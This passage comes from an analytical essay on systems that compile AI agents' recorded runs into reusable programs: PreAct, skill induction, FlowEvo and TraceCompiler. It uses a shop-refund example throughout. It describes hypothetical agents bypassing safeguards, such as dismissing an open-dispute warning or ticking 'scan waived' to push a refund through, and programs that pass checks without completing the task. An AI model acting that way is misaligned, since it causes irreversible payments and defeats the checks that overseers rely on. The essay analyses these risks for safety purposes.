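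Neither figure applies to kinds of refund that clerks have never paid. For those, the shop could use the tightest guard and send every request that the guard doesn't accept to a clerk. The log would never justify refusing a request outright, because the guard "always", which accepts every request, also fits the log.

Handing back only helps with doubts that the program can detect, so it would still pay the refund in case D without consulting anyone.

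### Screen checks during replay

PreAct replays an agent's successful runs on a phone or computer and can hand control back to the agent at every step. Each compiled program is a graph of states and actions, and it checks the screen in each state before acting. If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen. A successful replay does not need a language model at each step. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, Li found that replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than fresh runs.

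One of the stored programs adds a contact to an Android phone. The agent created it while adding someone called Emilia Gonzalez, and the program now accepts any name and number.

| State | What the program checks | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts app open | the "create contact" button is visible | tap it |
| Form open | a "First name" field is visible | type the first name |
| First name entered | a "Last name" field is visible | type the last name |
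| Last name entered | a "Phone" field is visible | type the number |
| Phone number entered | the label "Mobile" is visible | tap it |
| Phone type selected | the "Save" button is visible | tap it |
| Contact saved | no particular screen element | none |

Most of these checks look for the control that the next step needs and ignore the result of the previous step. The state "first name entered" passes if there is a last-name field, whether or not the first name is in its box. If the form shows all its fields at once, several of these checks would pass on an empty form. Li describes a check that the name field contains the typed value, but the printed program doesn't include it. This may explain a failure in the tests, in which a program for this task filled in the form and pressed "Save" but created no contact.

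Better checks could catch that failure, but they wouldn't show that adding the contact was appropriate. Suppose Emilia Gonzalez is already in the address book with an old number. Every button and field is in its usual place, so the program creates a second entry for her. The "Save" button shows only that the phone can save a contact. A screen check can serve as a guard only if the screen shows the fact that safety depends on, such as "dispute status: none", and the check reads it.

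Li also tested programs without the screen checks. In three matched comparisons, the versions with checks solved an average of 0.67 more tasks out of 15, which could easily be chance. Li attributes the small difference to the benchmark tasks being short and the screen rarely changing unexpectedly during a replay. That seems reasonable, and it means the tests provide little evidence about how well the checks work when something does go wrong.

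A failed check may not prevent an unsafe action, because PreAct then passes control to an agent whose job is to finish the task. Suppose the shop's payment page starts to show the warning "This order has an open dispute. Continue?" The refund program would probably stop, because the button it needs is no longer available, but the agent may press "Continue". If the payment goes through and passes the later tests, PreAct will store the new route, including the click that dismisses the warning.

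### Testing a program before storing it

Before storing a new program, PreAct resets the task to its starting state, runs the program again, and uses the benchmark's own evaluator to check whether the task is complete. It stores the program only if the replay finishes without an error and the evaluator passes it. Both conditions are useful because an action can fail silently while the system still holds a correct result from an earlier step, and a program can carry out every step without achieving anything.

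Li measured the value of this test by running each list of tasks twice, starting with an empty store. The table shows the average change in the number of tasks solved the second time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with the test | Change without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 | 1.75 |

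With the test, the agent therefore completed 1.75 to 2.6 more tasks per benchmark. The test helped in 13 of 14 paired comparisons and made no difference in the other, which is fairly convincing even though the lists were short. Without it, the store filled with programs that ran to the end but left the task undone, and the agent kept using them.

Yet on WebArena, even with the test, the number of tasks the agent solved fell from 6 out of 12 the first time to 2 the second. The test rejected about 83% of the new programs, often because they read a value from a page that had since changed, and PreAct made no other attempt at those tasks. Rejecting faulty programs is useful only if the system has another way to do the task. When Li changed the system to run the ordinary agent in such cases, it solved 6.25 tasks on its second attempt, the same as Muscle-Mem, a simpler system that replays recorded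 actions and calls the agent when a replay fails.

Compiling and testing a program also lengthened the first run, by 162% on Android and 217% on the desktop. If replays on those systems are as fast as the ones on WebArena, each saves about nine-tenths of a run, so it would take two repeats on Android and three on the desktop to make up the extra time. Li writes that the first repeat is enough.

The test provides almost no evidence about where a program is safe to use. It starts from the same situation as the original run and uses the same values, so a pass is only one more success in a situation the log already covers. The evaluator also checks only the final state, so a refund in case D would pass.

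Testing a new refund program by running it a second time on the real system would pay the customer twice, which is the kind of harm the test should prevent. Li acknowledges that the test assumes the task can be reset or safely repeated, and suggests that other tasks would need a read-only check of the result, a sandbox or a way to reverse the action. PreAct doesn't yet have any of these.

### Safety checks that no run needed

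PreAct stores the route that an agent took. Shao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Lifting Traces to Logic*, present Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction, which tries to recover the conditions behind the route as well. From a few recorded runs it builds a program with branches and loops, such as "open the fridge only if it is closed". The aim is to find the program $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} |R_\pi(\tau)| - \lambda |\pi|.$$

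Here, $R_\pi(\tau)$ is the set of states in the recorded run $\tau$ from which the program $\pi$ would reproduce the demonstrator's next actions. The program's length is $|\pi|$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. A program scores well if it is short and reproduces those actions from many recorded states.

The fridge condition can raise the score because some runs begin with the fridge closed and others with it open, and a program without the condition would reproduce only one kind of run.

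Now suppose the shop adds the condition "if a chargeback is open, stop" to its refund program. To make this as easy as possible, suppose the log also has a column for chargebacks. No customer in the six logged refunds had one open, so the new condition never changes what the program does on those runs. If the old program agreed with $N$ recorded states and had length $L$, the two scores are:

$$\text{without the check: } N - \lambda L \qquad\qquad \text{with the check: } N - \lambda(L+1).$$

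The safety check for an open chargeback lowers the score by $\lambda$. So does a check that the item has been returned, because the clerks had scanned the item in every logged run. For any positive $\lambda$, the highest-scoring refund program will contain neither check. The chargeback check can raise the score only if the log includes a run in which a clerk saw an open chargeback and did something else, such as phoning the bank.

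The actual system only approximates this calculation. A language model writes a program for each run and then merges the programs, and the system accepts a merged program only if it matches strictly more recorded states than the old one. A change that only adds a safety check can't meet this requirement. The model might still include a sensible check from the start, based on general knowledge about shops. But in one prompt, Shao and colleagues tell the model to keep preconditions "minimal and necessary", which helps keep the program tidy but is risky when a precondition guards payments.

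The system can add missing conditions later. When a program fails, it reports a reason, such as "the fridge is closed", and the agent looks for a way to recover. If the recovery works, the system adds it as a provisional branch and makes the branch permanent once it has consistently solved the same problem. If it doesn't, the system tightens the program's guard by changing its description to exclude that situation.

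| Benchmark | Success without later repair | Success with later repair |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 30.5% | 44.5% |
| TextCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 78.5% | 95.2% |

These gains are large for a system that began with only two examples of each type of household task, one purchase and three crafting runs. They also support the argument that successful runs leave out conditions that failures reveal.

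However, the repairs depend on failures that the program can detect. It can detect a closed fridge because the next action fails, but it misses a double refund because the run still ends in the state marked "success". A recovery can also weaken a guard, since it only has to finish the task. If the payment form rejects a refund because nobody has scanned the item, and the agent discovers that ticking "scan waived" gets it accepted, the system could add that step as a repair.

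### Admitting and withdrawing skills

Ren, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEvo*, describe an agent that also compiles its successful runs into skills, but with more checks than PreAct has. A new skill must pass three tests before the agent may run it directly:

- Other programs can call it in the intended way.
- It gives the right results when the system replays old examples and, where possible, tries it on held-out ones.
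- It doesn't import or call any code on a banned list.

A borderline skill can stay in the store as guidance for writing a new procedure, which is sensible because an old solution may contain useful steps even if it isn't reliable enough to run unchanged. The safety test is narrow, though. A refund program that calls only the approved payment function would pass even if it doesn't check for chargebacks.

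FlowEvo continues to assess a skill after admitting it, by comparing tasks in which the agent used the skill with similar tasks in which the system withheld it. In one run, the agent succeeded in 2 of 14 attempts with a skill for putting two objects away and in 1 of 3 without it, and the system withdrew the skill. This is very weak evidence against the skill, since a skill with no effect would produce a result at least this unfavourable about 46% of the time.

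Withdrawing the skill was still reasonable, because a mistaken withdrawal only adds some computation. The 12 failures before the withdrawal are more worrying. They did no damage in a simulated house, but 12 bad refunds of €200 each would have cost a shop €2,400. The system never withheld one other skill, so it had nothing to compare that skill's results with.

Ren and colleagues also weakened the entry requirements. The agent completed 85.6% of household tasks with the normal requirements, 84.1% when it could also compile skills from failed runs, and 83.8% when the researchers reversed a fifth of the success and failure labels. Neither drop was statistically significant. The researchers think the later comparisons caught most of the bad skills. PreAct has no similar way to withdraw a program that keeps failing, which may be why its entry test mattered more. Later comparisons can protect an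 agent's average score, but they can't undo payments made in the runs that supplied the data.

### Refusing to compile

TraceCompiler can refuse to produce a program. It accepts that one step depends on another only if the later step uses a value that can be traced to the earlier step's output and couldn't have come from the user's own words, a fixed setting, a default value or any other earlier call. For each accepted link, it records the value and the sources it ruled out, so a reviewer can check it. If another source remains plausible, it labels the link "suspected" and doesn't require the two steps to stay in order.

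This is a cautious rule for claims about data, but it can lead to careless actions. Suppose clerks always look up the scan before they pay, but no value from the scan goes into the payment. The rule then gives no reason to do the lookup first. A system designed mainly to avoid harm would keep the recorded order whenever it was unclear whether the order mattered, even if the workflow ran more slowly.

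El Yadouni and Li tried the system on two recurring tasks, one of which was requesting money through Venmo. The three recorded runs of that task contained 34 calls. The compiled workflow needed 11 calls to make the same three requests, assuming the user was already logged in.

They then withheld each of the three runs in turn and gave the workflow only the methods of finding the recipient that appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one run, so the result doesn't mean that the workflow was right 71% of the time. Two requests passed all seven of their checks. In the third, the recipient wasn't in the Venmo friends list and neither of the other runs had searched the phone's contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money and passed one check. This was a false refusal, but it was better than guessing who should receive the request. The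 result also depends partly on the researchers, who converted the workflow into code by hand and wrote special rules to interpret the requests.

They withdrew their claim that the workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, but their first correction was also wrong. The test program had searched the friends list without a name or page number, so it got only the first page, and the list appeared to be enough for only one task when it was enough for two. A round of review did not catch the mistake. Running a workflow gives better evidence than reading its traces, but the test program can also contain errors.

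The other task was to update a Spotify playlist using the songs on a to-do list. Its three runs contained 106 calls, but the exported log used the same name for viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one. The log had also lost the names of the songs and playlists. In all three runs, the agent had read the instructions for both adding and removing songs. The log didn't show which it had done, so TraceCompiler produced no workflow.

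Its rules also forbid leaving such a choice to a language model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have less evidence than the compiler. That reason is doubtful, because a model handling a new request could read the request, which might well contain the word "add". Refusing was still the right decision for this log, and more runs recorded in the same way wouldn't have helped. The researchers needed a log that kept the original names of the actions.

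This refusal is also hard to reconcile with the Venmo workflow, in which a language model chooses who receives a request for money, because a payment needs at least as much protection as a playlist. El Yadouni and Li themselves note that no person approves the model's choice, and they recommend approval for irreversible actions in real use.

A router decides whether a new request is similar enough to an old task to reuse that task's workflow, so in practice the router is the guard. The researchers didn't measure how often it chooses correctly. It also reads only the request, so it couldn't tell cases A and D apart if the customers sent identical emails.

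El Yadouni and Li also don't report how often the compiler refuses. They tried two of the 56 recurring tasks in the collection, and the compiler accepted one and refused the other. Even if they had chosen the two at random, that result would be compatible with a refusal rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. They say this rate is the number that matters for adoption, and that measuring it would take the fewest resources of any remaining experiment.

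The compiler requires at least three runs of a task, but three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Three runs may be enough to show which steps recur, but they are too few to justify an irreversible action.

### The cost of frequent hand-backs

In machine learning, selective classification is the study of programs that may decline to answer. Researchers usually describe such a program by its coverage, the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. A program can often lower its selective risk by deciding fewer cases, but only if it can identify the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

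Suppose the shop can divide 1,000 requests into four groups. 700 requests each have a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, 200 have a 0.8% chance, 80 have a 5% chance, and 20 have a 50% chance. A safe refund gains €2 and an unsafe one loses €200, as before.

| Requests paid automatically | Coverage | Unsafe share of payments | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 70% | 0.20% | €1,117 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.33% | €1,194 |
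| 980 | 98% | 0.71% | €546 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.70% | −€1,434 |

The best choice is to pay only the first two groups, which are both below the 1% limit. If the shop also paid the third group, the average risk would be 0.71%, still below the limit, but the extra payments would cost the shop €648. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately. A manager who sees only the average could approve a program that loses money on every group it has recently added.

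The calculation so far treats a hand-back as free. If each one also costs $c$, for example because a customer has to wait, the limit rises to $(b+c)/(b+h)$. A cost of €3 raises it from 1% to about 2.5%.

Handing back is also less useful if the person who receives the case makes mistakes. Suppose the clerk catches a share $d$ of the unsafe requests that reach her. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the program should act when

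$$q < \frac{b}{b+dh}.$$

If she catches half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. Her catch rate could fall this low if a cautious program sends her hundreds of ordinary refunds and she starts approving them out of habit. If the program hands back to an agent that would pay every unsafe request anyway, $d = 0$ and handing back provides no protection. In El Yadouni and Li's system, "escalation" can mean falling back to such an agent, stopping the compiler or not sending the request, and these have very different values of $d$.

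Frequent hand-backs also reduce the time that replay saves. If a replay is ten times faster than a fresh run and the program hands back 10% of tasks, the system is about five times faster overall. If it hands back 83%, the share of programs that PreAct's test rejected on WebArena, the system is only about 1.2 times faster. The speedup is smaller still if the program doesn't hand back immediately. When Li used a store of programs built from six desktop tasks on 30 new ones, the agent solved 56% of them, compared with about 67% in a single run without the store. In some cases it had chosen a program because of a few shared words, such as one for the Chrome browser when the task was about email. The screen checks failed, as they should have, but by then the agent had used up some of its limited steps.
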